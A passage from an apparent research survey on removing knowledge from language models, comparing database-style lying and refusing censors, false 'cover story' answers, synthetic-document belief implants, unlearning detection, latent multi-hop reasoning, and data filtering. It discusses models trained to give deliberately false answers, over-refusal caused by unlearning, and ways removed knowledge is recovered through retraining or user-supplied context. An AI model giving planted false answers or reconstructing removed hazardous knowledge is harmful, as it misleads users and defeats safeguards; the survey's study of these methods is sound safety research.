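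Lying avoids visible gaps but can lead to contradictions. Suppose the Enterprise is spying and the Voyager is not, and the policy protects two possible secrets, namely that the Enterprise is spying and that the Voyager is spying. A user first asks whether either ship is spying, and the database truthfully answers yes. The user then asks about the Enterprise. Answering yes would reveal the secret, but answering no would imply that the Voyager is spying, which the policy also forbids the user to conclude, even though it is false. If the database answers no for both ships, it contradicts its first answer, and the user knows that it has lied.

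A database that protects its secrets only by lying must therefore protect each secret and also their disjunction, the statement that at least one of them is true. It has to deny from the start that either ship is spying. The table shows how the three methods would handle the questions if the user began with no relevant knowledge and the database always had the true answer.

| Question, in the order asked | Truth | Lying only | Refusing only | Lying and refusing |
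|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is either ship spying? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Enterprise spying? | Yes | No | Refused | Refused |
| Is the Voyager spying? | No | No | Refused | Refused |

The combined method lies when only the true answer would reveal a secret, and refuses when a lie would reveal one too. In this example, it gives the same replies as the method that only refuses. But if the user skips the first question, the combined method can answer no for both ships, and its answer about the Voyager is true. The refusal method would still withhold that answer, although it is harmless. Combining the methods can therefore give users more useful answers than either method alone.

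Some databases can also return "don't know", which gives the censor another possible lie. Biskup and Weibert's censor uses it when neither "yes" nor "no" is safe. But "don't know" can itself be informative, and sometimes all three replies would reveal a secret. They call this a "hopeless situation" for a censor that can only lie. The administrator has to either prevent it by protecting more statements in advance or allow the censor to refuse to answer.

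Protecting the disjunction isn't always possible, because it is often a statement that must be true, as Studer and Werner (2014) note in *Censors for Boolean Description Logic*. If a policy hides both that Carl has cancer and that he does not, it is not credible to deny that one of the two is true. Even a disjunction that could be false may be hard to deny. In *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies*, Cima, Lembo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that protects its patients by concealing that it has any. Nobody would believe that a hospital has no patients, so they propose a policy language that can hide who the patients are without hiding that there are some.

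The better method depends on the policy and on what the user knows about it. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) considers policies that hide whether a statement is true or false from users who don't know which statements are protected. In that case, refusal can keep the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) compares twelve cases, which combine two kinds of policy, users who do or don't know the policy, and the three methods.

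Lying can work better than refusal, however. Studer and Werner studied databases that can store more complex statements. They proved that a censor that never lies can't both distort answers only when necessary and leave every secret deniable. A censor that lies can do both, so there is no need to combine lying with refusal in their setting.

All of these censors rely on a log of what each user has been told. Biskup's *History-Dependent Inference Control of Queries by Dynamic Policy Adaption* shows why with an example in which the secret is the combination of two facts. The database can truthfully confirm whichever fact the user asks about first, but then has to protect the other. An open-weight model has no such log, so its developer must choose one set of false answers that works for every user, whatever they ask and in whatever order.

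### Generic text in place of a book

The best-known early attempt to give a language model something like a cover story was *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich. They wanted Llama 2 7B to respond to text about Harry Potter as if it had never seen the books. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it favours their content even more strongly.
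2. Compare the copy's predictions with the original model's, and lower the scores of the words that the copy favours more.
3. Replace names and invented terms in the books with ordinary ones, and record what the original model predicts for the altered text.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the real text, using the generic predictions from the previous two steps as the right answers.

The second step uses the formula

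*v*_generic = *v*_original − α·max(0, *v*_copy − *v*_original)

where *v* is a model's score for a possible next word and α sets the size of the reduction. If the copy raises the score of "Hermione" after "his friends Ron and", the formula lowers it, and an ordinary name can take its place.

The fine-tuned model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. A score for familiarity with the books in its continuations fell from 0.29 to 0.007, and its results on general benchmarks hardly changed. But Aengus Lynch, Phillip Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* that it answered questions about Harry Potter about as well as the original did, so the generic text was covering knowledge that the model still had.

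It was also a weak cover story, because the method replaced words without building a consistent alternative world. Eldan and Russinovich noticed that if a passage names Harry and he then introduces himself, replacing only the second "Harry" would teach the model that he gives a false name. They adjusted the training to avoid such contradictions within a passage, but this did not make the model's answers to separate questions consistent. A user could notice the inconsistency by asking about the actor's films and then about who wrote the books.

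Wu and colleagues' experiments with invented families give more direct evidence about reasoning from retained facts. Of the four methods they tested, this one did the most damage, and it could make a target fact hard to derive only by destroying most of the facts around it.

### Trained ignorance

Other methods train a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the removed topic. That reply is honest if the knowledge is gone, but if the model still has it, the reply is like the false "don't know" that Biskup and Weibert's censor can give.

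This cover story rarely contradicts anything, but it doesn't lead a user away from the truth. A user who is told that the model doesn't know e5's pay band can still ask for e5's level and infer the band. A false band would at least give the user a reason to doubt the inference.

If a language model consistently says "I don't know" when asked about an obscure person, that may also suggest special training, because a model that has never learned about such a person will often invent an answer. A developer could make this less obvious by training the model to claim ignorance more widely, but users would lose more true answers.

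Some of that loss is unintentional. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xiaojian Yuan, Tianyu Pang and colleagues (2024) found that this training can make a model respond "I don't know" to questions it should still answer. They added a second training goal to preserve those answers, which produced IDK+AP, the method whose high refusal rate can mask retained knowledge.

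### Implanting a false fact

A more ambitious approach is to make the model treat something false as true. Simply training it on wrong answers mostly hides the facts it learned in its original training, as Deeb and Roger's retraining test showed.

Successfully editing one fact in a model may leave related facts unchanged. Roi Cohen, Eden Biran and colleagues (2023) tested this with 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives a man a new son, for example, the model should also treat that son as the brother of the man's other children. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such changes consistently. A user could expose a cover story of this kind by asking about the rest of the family.

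Synthetic document fine-tuning is meant to implant the surrounding facts too. Rowan Wang, Avery Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. The developer writes a description of a world in which the false statement is true, uses a language model to turn it into a large collection of varied documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, and fine-tunes the target model on them. The documents present the false statement and its consequences in many settings, much as ordinary training data would present a real fact. One use Wang and colleagues explore is teaching a model incorrect information about hazardous topics.

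Stewart Slocum, Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep such implants go in *Believe It or Not*. They used three kinds of test:

- **Generalisation.** Does the model use the false fact in related tasks, including rough estimates that depend on it only after several steps? A model with a false figure for a ship's speed should also give a journey time that fits that speed.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the false fact when someone challenges it or asks it to check its own answer?
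- **Internal representation.** Can a linear probe distinguish the model's activations for the false fact from those for facts it learned normally?

Instructions in the prompt and direct edits to the weights produced only shallow changes. Synthetic documents often worked much better, and many of the implanted facts behaved like genuine knowledge in all three kinds of test. This is the best evidence so far that a cover story in a model can survive reasoning.

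The exceptions were implants that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. These were brittle, and probes could distinguish them from genuine facts. A false answer about a removed fact may have the same weaknesses if the model still knows many things that support the true answer. An isolated fact, such as the year a small company was founded, should be much easier to replace than a scientific result that connects to the rest of its field.

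A developer could write documents that change the supporting facts too, just as the company changed e5's level to match the false pay band. But closing a channel this way has the same drawback as removing a whole set of supporting facts, and it also replaces each fact with a falsehood.

### Signs that a model has been changed

By Biskup and Weibert's standard, a model with a perfect cover story would answer exactly like one that never had the secret. Current unlearning methods fall well short of this. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Yiwei Chen, Soumyadeep Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell from a model's outputs whether it had undergone unlearning. They report more than 90% accuracy even when the questions were unrelated to the removed topic, and found that unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

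The classifier was trained on labelled outputs from models before and after unlearning, so a user with only one hosted model could not easily repeat the test. It also detects only that a model has been changed, not what was removed.

Implanting false facts in a model can leave traces that reveal their subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Differences in activations on the first few words of unrelated text often revealed the subject, including for models trained on synthetic documents about false facts. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed these traces. The comparison requires the weights of both versions, which people often have when someone modifies another developer's published model.

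Detection does more damage to a cover story than to a refusal. A user who knows that the answer to a yes-or-no question is false also knows the true answer. If the false answer is one of six pay bands, the user can rule out only that band, but might also realise that the topic is worth investigating elsewhere. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar leak through the pattern of deletions.

False answers may also show up in ordinary benchmarks. A model that has lost a fact and guesses among four options should be right about 25% of the time. A model that has learned a specific false answer will choose it whenever it is an option, and could score well below 25%. Such a score is a sign that the model learned something false, but an evaluator who looks only for a low score might mistake it for unusually thorough removal.

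### Who acts on the false answer

A cover story can waste an adversary's time, because they may rely on a convincing false answer, whereas after a refusal they would know to look elsewhere. The false destination in the ship's record works this way. It probably harms few honest users, since people who need to know where the Enterprise is going have clearance to see the second row.

A multilevel database can store a cover story in one row and the truth in a second row for users with higher clearance, but a language model has no equivalent of the second row. An open-weight model gives the same false answer to a student, a doctor and an adversary, and none of them can log in at a higher level to see the truth. A developer with a hosted model could give approved users a different version, but that relies on access control, which can also protect the original knowledge without giving anyone false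 information.

The harm also depends on how many people have an honest use for the fact. Few people outside a company need to know e5's salary, but many people use ordinary facts in biology and chemistry. A refusal leaves them without an answer but lets them know that they need another source. A false answer may harm them more, because they have no reason to check it. If the implant generalises as well as its developer hopes, it will also distort calculations and advice on questions that never mention the original fact.

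A developer could reduce this harm by publishing a notice that some answers on a topic are deliberately false, but the notice would also alert adversaries to the deception. Cuppens and Gabillon avoid this problem by showing their notes about cover stories only to cleared users, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't restrict access in this way. For an open-weight model, a refusal or a statement that the model lacks the information is therefore usually better than a false answer, even though it reveals that the developer tried to protect something.

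## Whether models derive what they were not taught

An inference channel matters only if someone can use it. A user can often combine the supporting facts a model has kept, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out. It is less certain that the model can combine them without help, which depends heavily on whether it can write out its steps.

### Combining two facts in one pass

A language model runs through its layers once for each token it produces, so if it has to answer immediately, it must do all its reasoning in a single pass. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests how well small models manage this. Karmim, Martí and colleagues invented 100,000 people and gave each six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies, then asked questions such as when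 a person's friend was born. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of those that combined two. The largest model, with 774 million parameters, did no better than the smallest, with 124 million.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of extra training text, most of which combined facts about some of the people. The best kind raised accuracy on new two-step questions about those people to 76%. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1% or 2%. The models had apparently learned connections about particular people, but not a general way to combine facts.

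*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model can know two facts but fail to combine them. Suppose a model knows that Camila's husband is Xavier and that Xavier works for Acme, and has to name the employer of Camila's husband. Its lower layers identify Xavier, which leaves its upper layers to find his employer. But when the model learned where Xavier works as a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only turned it into output. The upper layers therefore can't use the fact unless the model has also been trained on two-step questions that end with it.

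In experiments with invented symbols, models reliably combined two facts if the second had appeared during training in questions that required combining facts, and failed otherwise. A redesigned model that runs the same layers twice did much better on the questions that the ordinary model failed, so this weakness may disappear if developers adopt such designs.

Ordinary training seems to do little to teach models to combine stated facts, at least in models of moderate size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of public text. The prompt gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest models of the standard design reached about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage over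 guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

These results seem to make silent derivation unlikely, but most concern facts that researchers invented. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not silently combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could when one came from their original training. When the models could write out their steps, they answered two-step questions about the invented facts with high accuracy.

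Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models only on facts they already knew. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and Greenblatt designed the questions so that guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
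|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts in which the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question. This filler contains no information, but it gives the model more tokens to process before it answers, and it raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt warns of a small chance that Gemini sometimes used hidden reasoning, because its reasoning mode can't be switched off. Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5, and every model was near chance on four steps. Even so, scores have risen a lot since GPT-4, and the Opus and Gemini models tested are now old.

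The facts needed to derive a removed piece of science would mostly be ordinary facts from the original training, so Greenblatt's results are a better guide here than the experiments on invented people. Silent reasoning matters less in normal use, where models can write out as many steps as needed. It matters most for interpreting tests such as WMDP, where the model can't write out its steps.

### Inferring a fact from scattered examples

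A model might also infer a missing fact during training, from documents that never state it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five cities identified only by labels, such as "City 50337". The five cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

No single training example was enough to identify a city, because one distance only places it somewhere on a circle and several are needed to locate it. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of the unknown one, because they would have made the task too easy, and added random errors to the distances. They trained each model on about 5,000 examples per unknown city, then asked it which city a label stood for, with none of the examples in the prompt and no written reasoning.

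The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to choose a typical food of the unknown place, they gave the right option a 57% probability, even though the wrong options came from neighbouring countries.

Other tasks gave similar results. Models trained only on the results of coin flips learned whether a coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers could often write down the function that connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. But performance was unreliable, especially when the hidden pattern was complex.

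Later studies extended the finding beyond numbers and places. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models learned to make risky choices and could then describe themselves as risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) concerns models that use facts from earlier training to make sense of new examples. This process resembles the abductive channels in the database literature.

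A model can work out from thousands of distances that City 50337 is Paris, but it can't combine two facts about Zinedine's friend without writing out its reasoning. A likely reason is that training rewards the first inference. Treating City 50337 as Paris improves every prediction about its distances, whereas a model can memorise two separate facts perfectly without connecting them.

This matters for data filtering, because a filter that removes every statement of a fact may leave many hints about it. In the unknown-city task, however, the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to attach a new label to it. A developer who filters out a topic removes most of what the model would have known about it, so the model has much less to connect the hints to. The functions are a closer comparison, though still very simple, since some, such as adding 883 to a number, were unusual enough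 that the model had probably seen few examples of them.

Treutlein and colleagues also built training sets that contained little besides the hints. In ordinary training text, hints would be rarer and surrounded by irrelevant material, although the greater variety might help the model. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, where the reasoning would need to be much more complex.

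### Removed content in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they give an answer, and the working can contain material that the answer does not. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to reasoning models and tested them on WMDP. Judged by final answers alone, the unlearning seemed to work. The researchers then had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, sort the written reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter model into four groups:

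- irrelevant content
- facts or inferences relevant to the question
- reasoning that correctly ruled out a wrong option
- reasoning that pointed to the right answer

Any content relevant to the question counted as a leak, and leaks occurred in 19.7% of cases. This definition would include a true and harmless remark about biology, so the figure is not the share of questions that the model could answer.

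A model that writes down a removed fact in its reasoning hasn't necessarily derived it. It may still remember the fact, and the retraining tests on RMU suggest that it often would. Ruling out wrong options looks more like inference, but a model can do that from memory too. To distinguish inference from recall, evaluators would need to know which supporting facts the model used. The distinction makes little difference to users of an open-weight model, who can read all its working either way.

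*Position* (2026) argues that training on a set of documents can give a model abilities that go well beyond the examples in them, and that the model may keep these abilities even when it no longer repeats the examples. Qian and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether removed facts leak when a model reasons in a language other than English.

Wang and colleagues could not solve the problem by making the model skip its reasoning or by discouraging words such as "wait". They instead extended RMU to scramble the model's activations on the written reasoning as well, while training it on worked mathematics to preserve its general ability to reason. But Maccoby and Wang (2026) report in *REDaCT* that when they used this method to remove knowledge of invented authors, the model broke down on at least 95% of questions about those authors. It typically repeated fragments of text and never reached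 an answer. As with the NPO model that wrote nonsense, a score that suggests the knowledge is gone can come from a model that no longer works.

Their alternative, REDaCT, checks the reasoning one sentence at a time. When a small classifier finds a sentence that reveals removed information, the system does the following:

1. It deletes that sentence and everything after it.
2. It inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know.
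3. It has the model continue from there, and checks the new text.

In Maccoby and Wang's tests, the final answers revealed nothing about the removed authors, the reasoning revealed almost nothing, and the model stayed coherent. But as they make clear, the method leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is therefore a form of query restriction, and these results are not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

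### Models that never had the knowledge

Unlearning experiments can't easily show whether a model derived a fact or remembered it, because the model once knew the fact. A model trained on filtered data provides a clearer test, provided the filter removed every statement of the fact. If such a model answers correctly more often than it would by guessing, it must have inferred the fact.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how the researchers filtered the data. The full filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats, and a classifier then determined which of those to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering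 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one outside biology.

WMDP's answer options reveal a lot about the correct answer, so the researchers also scored each answer without showing the model the others. On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They also withstood far more additional training than models with unlearning-style safeguards. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps of such training is not very much in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, which are only a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

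They also tried adding false documents to the last phase of training. A language model produced these by rewriting texts about the removed topic with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other. The researchers expected this to make the removal more robust. The models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material afterwards, but they were no better protected overall, and their scores on the proxy questions often rose.

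Training on documents that contain false biology should not teach a model true biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents instead made the models familiar enough with the subject to use clues in the answer options. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately produced inconsistent errors, which gave the models no coherent false account to learn. That fits the database work on cover stories, where a false value also has to agree with the surrounding data.

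### Filtering smaller pieces, and pushing knowledge away

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss short hazardous passages in otherwise unrelated documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but it wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

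The models tested had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with filtered tokens replaced by blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering reduced biology scores only slightly.

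The study also suggests that a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

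Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combine filtering with a form of unlearning during the original training. They remove the documents with the most medical content from the training set. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text their largest models, with about a billion parameters, had to be trained on afterwards to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

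| Method | Further training needed (tokens) | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training, and every method eventually failed by this measure. Glarou and Jaggi describe the amounts as small and don't claim that the trend will continue in larger models or in hazardous subjects.

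These amounts are also far smaller than the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The studies used different subjects and model sizes, but much of the gap probably comes from what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, and a model can quickly get better at this by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues measured how often a model answered factual questions correctly. Even after the DETER model had caught up with the unfiltered model at predicting text, it still did worse on medical questions than the model trained on filtered documents. A claim that a model resists further training therefore means little unless the developer specifies what the model failed to regain.

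### What low scores leave open

None of these three studies tested whether a model could derive the missing knowledge by reasoning.

| Study | Largest model | What the researchers measured | Room for derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to proxy questions about biology | Only in a single pass |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Prediction of medical text, exam questions and written answers to health questions | Some in the written answers, but the model is very small |
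| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Prediction of medical text and of the right answers to medical questions | Only in a single pass |

The low scores suggest that, at this scale and with a filter this broad, the *Deep Ignorance* models inferred few of the removed facts during training. If they had pieced those facts together from scattered hints, as GPT-3.5 did with the unknown cities, they should have scored above chance when they couldn't compare the answer options.

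The *Deep Ignorance* results provide very little evidence about what a stronger model could work out in writing. The models had no training as assistants, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that can barely answer the questions with the relevant text in its training data is unlikely to reason its way to the answers without it. A much larger model with the same gap in its data would know more supporting facts and use them better.

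The researchers also didn't check which supporting facts the filters left behind. A filter that removes every document with two suspicious words probably removes many of these facts and so closes some inference channels by accident. But Rathi and Radford warn that some text improves a removed ability without containing any knowledge of the subject, so a classifier that looks for the subject will miss that text. They mention that the original GPT-2 learned basic French from stray phrases on English web pages.

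Even a high score on WMDP would not have shown that a model had dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the benchmark measures factual knowledge related to the risk, while real misuse might also require a model to interpret images or use tools.

### Supplying the missing piece

Perfect removal would still leave open what a user can add. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make this argument with a small world of animals. They call its basic facts axioms and the concepts built from them theorems:

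- An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A big, striped cat is a tiger.
- A big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model keeps the concepts "big" and "striped", which it also uses to represent zebras. If a user then describes a tiger in those terms in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Formally, the target *k* may lie outside Ω(*K*, *R*), the deductive closure of the model's retained knowledge *K* under the inference rules *R*, but inside Ω(*K* ∪ *P*, *R*), where *P* is what the user adds.

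The argument also applies to a model that never saw the removed material, so it holds for every method of unlearning or training-data filtering. Removing the axioms as well would prevent the problem but would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will always need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, and they doubt that such filters can be complete.

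The paper by Shumailov and colleagues is a conceptual argument with no experiment. *Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence, from a test of 1,000 questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on the topic, largely prevented this, but all the defences failed when the researchers combined the passages with further training. The test is easier than the situation described in the conceptual paper, because the model could find each answer in the passage. The results therefore show that the model could read about the topic, but not that it could derive a conclusion that neither the passage nor the model contained.

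The harm this adds is also limited. A user who can supply the missing piece already has it, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could use the tool without a model. For a user who already has the documents, the model adds help with understanding and combining them.

A hosted model's ability to use supplied information can even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter sensitive material out of the model, keep it in a separate database, and give the model access to that database only when serving trusted users. This would work somewhat like clearance levels, which language models otherwise lack, because the sensitive facts would no longer be in weights that every user shares.

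### A better reasoner can reach more

Pure mathematics shows how much derivation depends on the reasoner. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first full proof in 1995. The statement had always followed from the accepted axioms, or in database terms had been in their deductive closure, but for more than 350 years nobody had managed to prove it. The rise in Greenblatt's scores between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that language models are becoming better reasoners.

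A strict closure test checks whether a target follows from the facts and rules at all, however hard the derivation is. This requires a complete list of facts and rules, which nobody has for a large model. Evaluators instead check whether a particular reasoner, such as the model under test or a second model acting as judge, can derive the target. The judge in Wei and colleagues' experiments sometimes missed inferences of several steps, which a later model might find. A result of "not derivable" therefore means only that one reasoner didn't derive the target, and it can go out of date even if the released model doesn't change.

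The reasoning applied to a model's knowledge can improve after its weights are published. People can train the model to reason better, or pass its answers to a newer model that combines them, much as the second model did in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test whenever a model that reasons better appears, and change the hosted model's safeguards in response.

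This argument is weaker if the newer, stronger model already knows the target fact, because a user would then have no reason to extract supporting facts from the older one. It matters most when the stronger models have also had the knowledge removed, or when their developers guard it well.

### What reasoning cannot supply

Success in mathematics may be a poor guide to other subjects, because mathematical results follow from axioms, while most facts about the world don't follow from anything a model is likely to know. A good reasoner can infer e5's pay band from the career ladder, but not the exact salary within it. An engineer can estimate a ship's top speed from its design, but its speed on a given voyage also depends on the hull's condition and the weather, so someone has to measure it. Better reasoning doesn't help a model derive a target fact that lies outside the closure.

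Mathematicians can also check each step of a proof, and a program can often do it for them. In a practical subject, a plausible step may be wrong in a way that only an experiment would reveal, and the chance of an error grows with each step. If each step has a 90% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a chain of ten has about a 35% chance of being right throughout. Practical skill is even harder to derive, because people often learn it by doing the work and never write it down in full.

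*Deep Ignorance* offers a related explanation for why filtering works better on some things than others. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably produced models that resist toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such behaviour needs no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents. Removing those documents removes the facts if the model can't reconstruct them from general knowledge.

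The reply has limits, however. A user may not need an exact value. The example of the unknown cities shows that a model can turn many imprecise measurements into a good estimate, and a channel can be serious even if it only narrows a long list of possibilities to two or three. A model with access to a search engine can also look up a measurement it could not derive. Developers also want to remove some conclusions, such as which of several known methods would suit a purpose, and these may well follow from general knowledge.

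As models get better at reasoning, claims to have removed conclusions therefore weaken more than claims to have removed measurements or hands-on skill. No one can say how long a removal is likely to last unless the list of target facts separates these kinds of knowledge. WMDP's biology questions cover history, technical knowledge and practical know-how, but a single accuracy score doesn't show how many of the lost answers a better reasoner could recover.
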